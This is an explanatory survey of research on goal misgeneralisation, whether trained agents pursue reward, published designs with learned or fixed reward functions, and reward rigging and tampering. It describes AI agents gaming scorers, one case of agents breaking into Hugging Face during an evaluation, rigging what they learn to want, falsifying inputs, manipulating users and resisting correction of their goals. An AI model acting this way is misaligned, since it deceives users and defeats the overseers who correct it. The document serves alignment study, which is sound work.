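*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

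The reward function was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in levels where both led to the same place. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent can also learn to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels without any reward information from them.

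More variety does not always work so quickly. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to go to that corner. It kept relying on location until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The designers could have meant either the colour or the shape, and the agent could not have learned which from its training.

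In a third environment, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped them earn more reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in their inventory. Collecting keys was a more frequent sign of progress than opening chests. A reward for opening boxes helped the agents in Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment for a similar reason, but those researchers deliberately searched for the substitute reward.

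Even a simple agent may not have one definite goal. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent's policy together with a value function, and each learned a different substitute for the coin. The value function gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, away from the position its value function rated highest. A network's value estimates may therefore be a misleading guide to what its policy will do.

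Langosco and colleagues noted that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. "Go right" can be a simple habit, without search or an explicit goal. Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns systems that plan towards unintended targets. The Sokoban network planned towards the intended targets, while the CoinRun agent competently pursued an unintended target without any evidence of planning, so each experiment supports only part of that argument.

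### Whether trained agents pursue reward

An agent that understood its training could also adopt the reward itself as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is unlikely to become a trained agent's main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

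His argument starts from the premise that, in training, reward arrives after an action and changes the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the action were probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. Later the robot may learn that the button controls its training. But if it already aims to put rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could train it to care about the button instead.

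Turner answered the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the bin. He also pointed to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making it their main aim. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if they explore more thoroughly than he considered realistic outside simple environments.

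Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, set out the opposing argument, which concerns advanced agents that understand their situation. If such an agent aims at anything other than its score, some training tasks will probably make that aim conflict with the score. Training will then push the agent towards whatever scores higher. After enough of these conflicts, the agent may simply try to score well. Kokotajlo also listed weaknesses in this argument. The conflicts may be too rare to matter in a limited amount of training, and most people do not organise their lives around the reward signals in their brains.

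The disagreement is partly about which systems are in question. In 2023, Turner added that his essay addresses policy-gradient training without a world model. Even there, a network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn to respond to them. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network without memory learns to pull left and will keep doing so after the reward moves to the right, at least until further training changes it. A recurrent network that has trained on many such switches can change levers when the rewards stop, even with its parameters frozen. RL², the method that competed with learned rewards in the gridworlds, works this way. Its behaviour follows the reward signal, although in such a simple task collecting reward and doing the task are the same thing.

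The two views make different predictions when reward and the intended task separate:

| Situation | If the agent pursues reward | If reward has only shaped its aims |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that a flaw in the scorer gives full marks for no work | It uses the flaw, even against instructions | It does the task, unless training has already strengthened such shortcuts |
| The object that earned reward moves | It follows the object, if it knows what earns reward | It may go to the old location |
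| It knows that nobody is scoring it | It may lose interest, or do what would have scored well | It carries on as before |

The CoinRun agent behaved as the right-hand column predicts. But it had no information that it was in training or that the coin was the intended goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that do have such information. Language models can have a good deal of information about their training. In a test by Ngo and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

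Recent agents also act on this kind of knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answer keys.

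This fits the prediction that capable agents will pursue their score and counts against the view that they will ignore how they are judged, but it does not establish that the score was their final aim. An agent that wants to complete its task may also investigate the scorer if that is the only way to learn what counts as completion, and training may have strengthened this habit because it often helped. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent a clear task and a scorer that plainly rewards something else. Kokotajlo suggested such traps, in which an agent earns a high reward for obviously breaking its written instructions. The test would be more informative if the agent also faced the same choice without a scorer.

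A language model might also seek reward because of the text it was trained on. Kokotajlo described a preliminary experiment in which models sometimes tried to get reward even when told not to. This depended partly on whether their training text included documents claiming that models tend to exploit their rewards. Turner had not analysed the effects of pretraining on text, but the result is consistent with his account of how reward strengthens existing computations. If a model already tends to think about its score when reinforcement learning begins, reward can strengthen that tendency.

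Forecasters who worked through the same arguments still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated which goals would feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, a hypothetical AI that automates much of AI research. Kokotajlo gave reward or reinforcement a 50 per cent chance, while his colleagues gave it 5 and 20 per cent. For goals that had merely accompanied reward in training, including generally useful ones such as acquiring resources, the three estimates were 50, 80 and 50 per cent. An agent can have several goals, so the figures need not add up to 100. All three gave at least an 80 per cent chance that the agent would pursue different goals in different circumstances. If it did, a test in one setting could miss the goal that matters in another.

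## Published designs for advanced AI and the comparison with the brain

The goals of a system like Agent-3 would depend partly on how its developers build it. Several prominent researchers have published designs for very capable AI, and each design has a component that determines which outcomes count as good. The designs differ in what this component is and what can change it. They are mostly plans without experiments, so they are better evidence of what their inventors expect to build than of what works.

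### Rewards made from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver helped create the Go program AlphaGo. He and Sutton object to the way developers usually reward language models, in which an expert judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from a person who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

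A single measurement, such as a heart rate or an exam result, makes a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for a user who asks to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

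Suppose the network scores a day as 0.6 × steps + 0.4 × sleep, with steps measured in units of 10,000 and sleep in units of eight hours. A day with 12,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 1.02, and a day with 8,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 0.88. The agent therefore encourages the user to get up early and walk. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes the weights to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep. The scores become 0.885 and 0.94, so the agent starts to recommend more sleep. The new reward ranks the two days differently, so the agent's goal has changed, although the outer loop still aims to satisfy the user.

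In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward and the network as an intrinsic reward function that helps maximise it. This makes their design a case of the optimal reward problem. They also suggest that the agent could use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, including the reward, and plan from those predictions. Such an agent would learn its reward function and plan to maximise it.

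However, they propose learning the reward so that users can steer the agent, and they do not claim that it makes the agent more capable. They mention the hypothesis that even one fixed signal could produce broad intelligence if an agent maximised it well enough in a complex environment. AlphaProof, a mathematics program and one of their main examples of learning from experience, also had a fixed standard. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, whose rules do not depend on what the program learns. They only sketch the adjustable reward network, and say that other approaches may be possible.

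Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, January 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the company is committed to reinforcement learning, which the magazine explained as learning to maximise a reward set by the person training the model. This explanation is about the technique in general and doesn't establish what Silver's reward function will be.

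### Whether user feedback can correct a bad reward

Silver and Sutton present the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other when somebody games them, and they concede that an adjustable reward does not guarantee good results.

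Some AI safety researchers also expect reinforcement learning to become central to advanced AI, but think this safeguard would fail. One objection is that adjusting the weights helps only if some setting of the weights is safe. A powerful agent with a reward for heart rate, sleep and steps could falsify the readings or force the user to exercise, and reweighting the three signals would not remove the incentive to do either. The user's satisfaction is another signal, which the agent could raise by deceiving or pressuring the user. An agent that plans well enough could also foresee that people will correct its reward, and act to stop them.

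The objection holds only if every reward the network could express is dangerous, which nobody has proved. The network in Silver and Sutton's sketch can do more than weigh a few measurements. Its inputs also include the agent's interactions with the user, so it could learn to penalise threats and false readings. But it would have to recognise them in forms that no user had complained about, and the first serious case might be impossible to reverse.

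The objection concerns whether the resulting goals would be good, and gives little reason to doubt that developers will build such systems. The same critics expect developers to keep correcting visible faults in the reward and the training environment, producing increasingly useful agents for a long time before the method fails. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the method.

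### Designs that keep the reward fixed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, published a design in 2022 in which the agent cannot learn what counts as good. The agent tries to minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. Designers hard-wire an intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's immediate discomfort, as pain and hunger do for animals. A critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a situation. The agent uses a world model to imagine the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest expected cost. In reinforcement learning terms, the intrinsic cost is a fixed reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value function. LeCun made the intrinsic cost unchangeable to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting.

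Researchers who want to build brain-like AI make a similar division. In their account, the brain's reward function consists of innate drives, which depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem and make pain bad, and eating when hungry and being liked good. Other areas, including the cortex, learn to predict what will happen and how good it will be. In an artificial version, an engineer would write the reward function, and the system would learn a world model and a value function throughout its life.

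Both designs allow for complicated goals. An agent that has learned that money leads to food will plan to get money, even though its reward function does not reward money directly. A brain-like agent can also keep a goal that its reward function would not support, as long as it avoids the experience that would correct its values, like people who refuse to try an addictive drug. An engineer could also put a learning algorithm inside such an agent's reward function, which would bring it close to Silver and Sutton's design.

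### An agent that revises its own standard

Campolo's essay *Free agents* proposes the most radical change. A designer gives the agent an initial evaluation, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent also has "mental actions", such as copying information into a workspace, changing it there and storing the result. It learns to combine these actions into reasoning, which it can then use to rewrite the evaluation, so it may end up valuing something its designer never intended.

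Campolo's design is meant to produce a machine with its own understanding of good and bad. He argues that a system that only maximises its designer's measure, even a moral one, would act on the designer's understanding. He compares the machine to people, whose early behaviour follows evolved feelings and who may later change their values by thinking about them. For example, an atheist who used to be religious no longer values prayer.

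Campolo does not specify what would make one revision better than another. The agent learns to reason while acting on its current evaluation, so at first it will probably learn reasoning that helps it reach states the evaluation rates highly. Rewriting the evaluation would usually make it harder to reach those states, so something else must lead the agent to revise it, such as a rule from the designer or a habit of reasoning carried over from other problems. The essay includes no code or experiments, and Campolo expects that in a very simple environment the agent would never learn to reason.

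He suggests a test with language models. A researcher would ask a model to give moral scores to some sentences, try to get it to reason about morality, and then ask for the scores again. He points out that if the scores changed, the researcher would still have to find out why. The model might simply be following hints in the conversation.

| Design | What defines a good outcome | What can change this definition |
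|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | A neural network that combines measured signals | Feedback from users |
| LeCun | A hard-wired intrinsic cost | Nothing that the agent learns |
| Brain-like agents | A reward function that engineers write | The engineers, unless they build in a learned part |
| *Free agents* | An evaluation of states, initially from the designer | The agent's own reasoning |

Leading researchers therefore disagree about whether advanced AI will learn its reward function. Sutton has backed designs that do, but he has also backed OaK, which takes its main reward from outside the agent.

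### The argument that nobody can write the goal by hand

LeCun's hard-wired cost assumes that designers can write down an adequate standard in advance. Researchers at an AI safety company argued in 2023 that for complex goals this is practically impossible, so advanced AI will have to learn its utility function, meaning the function that scores how desirable each state of the world is. Their argument has four steps:

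1. An agent that plans must score futures that it has only imagined, and the environment does not supply these scores.
2. If the scoring function uses the agent's observations, its designers must know in advance what success will look like through the agent's sensors. Anything out of view counts for nothing, and a new sensor can make the function useless.
3. If it uses the agent's internal picture of the world, its designers must know how a future system will represent things. The function will also break if the agent learns to represent them differently.
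4. Designers will therefore have to train the scoring function on examples, so its content will depend on data and may change with the agent's experience.

A robot that keeps a warehouse tidy illustrates the difficulty in the second step. If it earned points for every tidy shelf in its camera image, it would lose points whenever it turned the camera away, so it would score best by standing still with the camera pointed at a tidy shelf. The argument does not apply to games such as chess and Go, in which a few lines of code can define winning.

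The first step applies only to agents that score imagined futures. AlphaStar, for example, did not plan in this way and learned from a fixed reward for winning. In discussion, one critic objected that the argument conflates reward, value, utility and goals. Once these are separated, the first step shows that a planner needs a learned prediction of reward, but leaves open whether it also needs a learned definition of reward.

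This distinction matters less while the agent is only imagining an outcome, because it will act on a wrong prediction just as it would on a wrong definition. Once the outcome arrives, a real reward can correct a wrong prediction, but a wrong definition would go uncorrected because the agent would use it to judge the outcome.

Designers have ways around the problem with observations in the second step. A function of everything the agent has observed so far, not just the current image, could give credit for shelves out of view, although it would be harder to write. Some goals also have a reliable outside check, such as an exam or a laboratory measurement, so designers don't have to describe what success looks like to a camera.

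Language models have weakened the third step. Designers can now write a standard in words and have a trained model judge whether a situation meets it, as SIMA 2's developers did with their rubric. The argument still partly applies, because the model's understanding of the words is learned. But the written standard can stay the same while the agent changes how it represents the world, and the designers can freeze the judging model. A function that is trained once and then frozen is learned but does not change with the agent's experience, so the last step establishes less than it seems to.

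The conclusion also applies only when designers want a system to have a specific, complicated goal. It does not rule out somebody building an agent with a flawed hand-written reward function. Some supporters of brain-like AI think a quite simple reward function would be enough for a system far more capable than people, though not for a safe one. The argument is therefore about what it takes to give a system the goals its designers want. It does not show that a system needs a learned reward function to be highly capable.

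The paper also predicts, reassuringly, that a planner searching hard enough for high scores would find errors in its learned utility function, and that its behaviour would then become incoherent and ineffective. Planners do find such errors, and more search makes the problem worse. If all the available plans are equally good, and the scoring function's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking of ten plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2 points.

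Another critic replied that an agent can act coherently on a faulty utility function. A trained network tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of situation, so an agent whose function always overrated one strange outcome could pursue that outcome competently. If the errors instead varied at random from moment to moment, the agent might well keep abandoning one plan for another.

### How people acquire new goals

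Evolution is the best-known example of a search over reward functions. Natural selection gradually favoured drives that led animals to eat, avoid injury and mate, because animals with those drives left more descendants. Each trial took a lifetime, and an animal's genes could not carry what it had learned to its offspring. Because this outer loop changes the reward function between lives, it doesn't show that anything changes the function during an animal's life.

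People take up new goals during their lives. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, reviewed evidence that people's current goals affect what they find rewarding. For example, runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had aimed for. People can also treat a new, otherwise neutral outcome as a success, and learn from it, as soon as it fits their current goal. Information with no practical use can produce brain responses similar to those for food and other basic rewards.

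Molinaro and Collins think the mechanisms that regulate rewards probably evolved, but find it hard to explain the variety of human rewards on evolutionary timescales. People put effort into Sudoku puzzles and races that do little for their immediate survival. They also adopt goals from one another, which can save them from working out for themselves whether a goal is worthwhile.

The supporters of brain-like AI explain the same behaviour with a fixed reward function. In their account, a mathematician wants to prove a famous theorem because solving problems has satisfied curiosity and won admiration in the past, and both of these are innate rewards. The proof has a high learned value but is not rewarding in itself, and the reward function has not changed. A prisoner who endures torture to protect a secret is a harder case, because the prisoner may seem to have acquired a goal that outweighs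 basic drives. They reply that social drives are also part of the reward function, and that for some people they are stronger than pain.

This explanation also has to account for how someone can learn from a neutral outcome. Under the temporal-difference formula, the agent learns from r + γV(s′) − V(s), so an outcome without any reward can still reinforce the preceding action if its learned value is high. If r is 0, γ is 0.9, V(s′) is 1 and V(s) is 0, the correction is 0.9, the same as for a reward of 0.9 followed by a state with no value. Learning from a new kind of success therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward function has changed.

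The two accounts make different predictions about an acquired goal that never leads to an innate reward. If only the goal's value has changed, that value should gradually fall with repeated disappointment. If the goal has become part of the reward function, it should remain rewarding for as long as the person has it. Testing this in people would be difficult, because reaching almost any goal can satisfy curiosity or win approval. If those drives can explain every goal that lasts, no behaviour counts against the account in which only the value changes.

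The dispute is partly about where to draw the boundary of the reward function. Molinaro and Collins describe a theory in which the reward for eating is how much it reduces the gap between the body's present and ideal states. Suppose the ideal is 100 units of energy. Someone at 60 who eats a meal worth 30 units reduces the gap from 40 to 10, for a reward of 30. Someone at 95 who eats the same meal widens the gap from 5 to 25, for a reward of −20. The same formula therefore makes the meal rewarding for one person and unpleasant for the other.

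A goal can be an input to a fixed formula in the same way. If the formula is "reward whatever achieves the current goal", a person could find different things rewarding every day without the formula changing. Many artificial agents that set their own goals already work like this. For these agents, knowing how they get their goals is more informative than knowing whether the formula is fixed.

Some innate drives may also need a learned part. Evolution could connect pain to particular nerves, but it could not have prepared the brain to recognise a compliment in a language that did not yet exist. A drive to be admired must therefore rely on something the person learned about language and other people. If so, even a largely innate reward function changes somewhat over a lifetime. The 2023 argument implies the same for any fixed goal that depends on the agent's understanding of the world.

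### A simulation in which rewards change

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested whether changing rewards could keep a simulated population alive. Simple creatures called Ents live in a three-dimensional world, where they eat plants, reproduce, and can pick up or exchange various items. They all share one policy, which PPO trains continuously on their combined experience. Their reward at each step is

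R = θ₁ × food eaten + θ₂ × offspring + θ₃ × pain + Σ θⱼ × change in item j

where each θ is a weight. There are seven weights in all, and the weight for pain never changes. Each Ent inherits the others from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward of each kind an Ent collects by a given age. When a mother reproduces, the program compares her own total with that expectation. If she has collected more reward from coins than expected, her offspring gets a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, both go down.

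By itself, this rule only passes on the mother's habits, whether or not coins are good for the Ents. But Ents that waste less time on coins have more offspring, so lower weights for coins spread through the population.

Bailey set the initial weight for coins at 0.3, the same as for food, although coins were useless. In earlier tests with fixed behaviour, populations always died out when 50 or more coins appeared every ten seconds, because the Ents spent too much time collecting them. The table gives the percentage of populations that survived as Bailey increased the supply well above this level, with 10 to 12 runs for each result.

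| Condition | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, fixed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Policy learns, fixed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Policy learns, weights change | 80 | 83 |
| Policy learns, weights change, bodies evolve | 75 | 0 |

Learning with fixed weights only delayed the collapse. With the faster rise, it extended average survival from 5,020 to 7,925 seconds. When the weights could change, the weight for coins fell to about 0.04 or lower in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins uncollected. In another experiment, Bailey introduced new items and started their weight near zero. When the items provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight rose to its maximum of 1, and the Ents learned to collect them. It stayed near zero when the items were useless coins.

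The method did not always work fast enough. When coins became a weak poison and the supply rose slowly, 75 per cent of populations survived, but none survived when the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster. Bailey changed the strength and the speed together, so the result does not show which was responsible. When the Ents' bodies could evolve as well, the populations died out under the faster rise in coins, probably because harmful physical variations reduced their numbers before the weights could adapt.

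This is a real performance gain, but over a weak baseline. Bailey deliberately gave the Ents a reward function that was bad for the conditions they would face, and a designer could have prevented the problem by setting the weight for coins to zero. The case for changing weights is stronger when nobody can predict which items will be useful. His comparisons also omit a version in which the inherited weights change at random. Natural selection might have found good weights that way too, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of adjusting them according to the mother's experience.

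The simulation also differs from a person who takes up a new goal. Each Ent keeps the same weights for life, and the weights change only between mother and offspring. The program can't add a new kind of reward, because Bailey wrote the list of seven terms, much as the researchers chose the 13 events in Capture the Flag. The Ents also have no world model to help them plan towards their rewards.

Bailey also points out that the purpose of a changed weight may not be clear from its value. The weight for food might rise to its maximum because eating so much drove out another species that competed for space, but an observer might conclude that the population needed to eat more. People inspecting an advanced system's learned reward function could make the same kind of mistake, even if they could read every term.

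### From animals to machines

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so some researchers expect advanced AI to resemble the brain. They point out that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts about 15 years and five billion dollars. Critics answer that the learner also benefits from evolved vision, years of everyday experience, and roads and cars that engineers have spent a century adapting to people. A supporter of brain-like AI accepted these points and added that people's advantage over current systems does not come from better reward functions. The brain therefore provides little evidence that learning a reward function improves performance, even for those who take it as their model.

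Evolution also had fewer ways to shape behaviour than developers have. It worked only through genetic change and selection, while developers can give a system instructions, show it examples of good behaviour and inspect it for mistakes. A reward function that works in many situations is a natural solution under evolution's limits. Developers can give a language model a new task in a sentence without changing its training reward, and this achieves much of what people achieve when they take up a new goal.

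The biological evidence is more useful against the assumption that a fixed reward function keeps a system's goals fixed. If the brain's reward function is mostly innate, as the supporters of brain-like AI believe, largely the same drives have led people to become monks, mathematicians and marathon runners. A developer who built an agent on this model could freeze the reward function and still see the agent's goals change with experience. If people learn new rewards, the evidence supports learned reward functions more directly, but it still shows only that a general intelligence can learn its rewards.

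Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore gives a better reason than the brain does to expect learned reward functions. Users want different things from the same assistant, and most could not write a reward function for what they want. A network that builds one from their requests and complaints would meet a practical need, whether or not it made the agent more intelligent.

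## Why developers might keep the reward function fixed

An assistant whose reward depends on user feedback, as in Silver and Sutton's proposal, could change that reward by influencing the user. To avoid this, developers might set the reward function before training and keep it fixed, even if letting it change would improve performance.

### How an agent can steer what it learns to want

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. In their model, an agent acts for a fixed number of steps and produces a history h of actions and observations. The learning process then assigns each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h). The agent tries to maximise the average of

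score(h) = Σ P(R | h) R(h)

The agent can raise this score by doing well according to a given reward function, or by producing a history that makes an easy reward function more probable.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that the process will arrive at. It is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy. Armstrong and colleagues also defined a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if

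P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment, including what people in it would say if asked, and the sum covers all the environments that the agent considers possible. The environment alone then determines the right reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in.

The main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career the child adopts.

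| Choice | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Reward function learned | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father is better according to both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

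An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

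Armstrong's essay *Reward function learning* points out that extra knowledge can also make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose a child will choose a career by asking one parent. If the child has no idea what either parent will say, choosing whom to ask does not favour either career. Once the child can predict the answers, choosing whom to ask becomes a way to choose the career. More capable agents will probably be better at predicting people's answers, so a process that was safe with a weak agent may not be safe with a strong one.

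### What happened in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. It could visit the father nearby or the mother farther away. It gave both careers equal weight until the first answer it heard fixed its reward function. For comparison, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They also trained a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function was set by what the mother would say if asked, even if the agent never asked her.

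| What the agent knew | What the ordinary agent did | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Avoided both and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asked the father and followed his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
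| The parents agreed, but not on which career | Asked the father and followed his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second case, the agent avoided asking a question because the answer would have given it a harder goal. A developer who looked only at the agents' own scores would prefer this agent, which scored 4.9, to the counterfactual one, which scored 0.9. The apparent gain would come entirely from rigging. The agents learned by Q-learning and had no world model, so an agent can learn such habits by trial and error, without planning to manipulate anybody.

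The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written down in an hour if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but gains nothing by doing so. Working out what people would have said is difficult. The method also prevents people from correcting the reward in response to what the agent does, and the researchers acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

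An AI can also learn bad goals through an uninfluenceable process. In his essay, Armstrong notes that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a reward function that never changes. He concludes that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits.

In the discussion beneath it, a reader suggested separating the part of the system that learns people's values from the part that acts, so that the system never predicts how its questions will change the answers. Armstrong replied that asking people what they want partly creates their preferences, and that there is no clear line between manipulating them and helping them make up their minds. The reader's proposal would prevent a planner from deliberately manipulating people, but it would not by itself stop trial and error from favouring questions that happened to produce easy goals.

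These results apply to agents that gain from changing their future reward function. LIRPG, which learns intrinsic rewards by gradient, treats the current reward function as fixed when it updates its policy, so the update does not reward the agent for influencing the next reward function. Silver and Sutton's proposed assistant is more likely to gain from such changes, because it would act over long periods while the user's feedback kept adjusting its reward.

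### Tampering with the reward

An agent might also interfere directly with its reward mechanism, which researchers call reward tampering or wireheading. The second term comes from a science-fiction story about people who electrically stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two forms. The agent may edit the system that assigns reward, or change its picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. For example, an agent that values rabbits might fill a simulation with them instead of looking after real ones.

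Whether an agent would rewrite its reward function depends on how it judges the result. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each plate it washes. It can wash ten plates, or rewrite its reward function to give 100 whatever it does. If it compares the rewards it expects to receive, it will choose rewriting, which gives 100 instead of 10. If it scores both futures with its current reward function, it will choose washing, which scores 10, while rewriting scores 0 because the robot washes no plates.

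Herd and colleagues thought the second way of judging would work in principle but might take too much computation. The agent would have to predict the state of the world for every option, including what to think about next. An agent that relies on quick estimates learned from past rewards uses far less computation but cannot make this judgment. They suggested a compromise in which the agent uses quick estimates to guide its thoughts and full predictions to choose its actions.

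An agent that judges everything by its current reward function also has a reason to resist correction. If the robot's owner starts rewarding it for mopping floors instead, it can expect to wash fewer plates, which is bad by its current standard. A developer who wants the reward function to keep changing therefore has to stop the agent from seeking changes that make reward easier to get, without making it oppose useful ones. If the reward function is fixed, the developer can lock the agent out of the reward code and doesn't need it to accept revisions, though the agent may still falsify the inputs to that code.

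### Rewards that mistake means for ends

A learned reward can cause trouble even if the agent never tries to influence it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes vegetables for her goal will cook more of them instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

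In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant has confused reward with value. Let r be the person's true reward function and V* the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive c and some constant k,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV*

The constants allow for differences in scale that do not affect which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the learned reward is the value function.

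The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach the terminal goal, which has a large reward, it must pass through an instrumental goal with a reward of −1. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but after the terminal goal it returns to the common state, where it has to wait a long time for another chance.

Even a small error in the learned reward can matter. Suppose the terminal goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 98 steps. A round trip takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a value of 99.01 and the instrumental goal has a value of 97.02. The instrumental goal's value is this high because reaching it ends the wait. The table shows what happens if the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value.

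| Reward function | At the instrumental goal | At the terminal goal | Average per step from round trips | Average per step from staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 0.99 | −1 |
| With 3 per cent value | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.02 | 1.94 |

The two reward functions are almost identical at the terminal goal, but an agent that maximises the second stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. With these numbers, any degree of conflation above about 2 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a very small degree of conflation has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

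A small error does so much damage because the agent can collect it at every step but can collect the large reward only once per trip. A potential-based bonus avoids this because, without discounting, it adds up to zero over any path that returns to its starting point.

The standard method of fitting a reward model encourages this mistake. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people compare two clips only by the rewards within them, but people may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues assumed instead that people add the value of a clip's last state to the rewards before it. Under that assumption, they proved that the standard method learns the value function, apart from a constant, when given unlimited comparisons of single steps that together connect all the states. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

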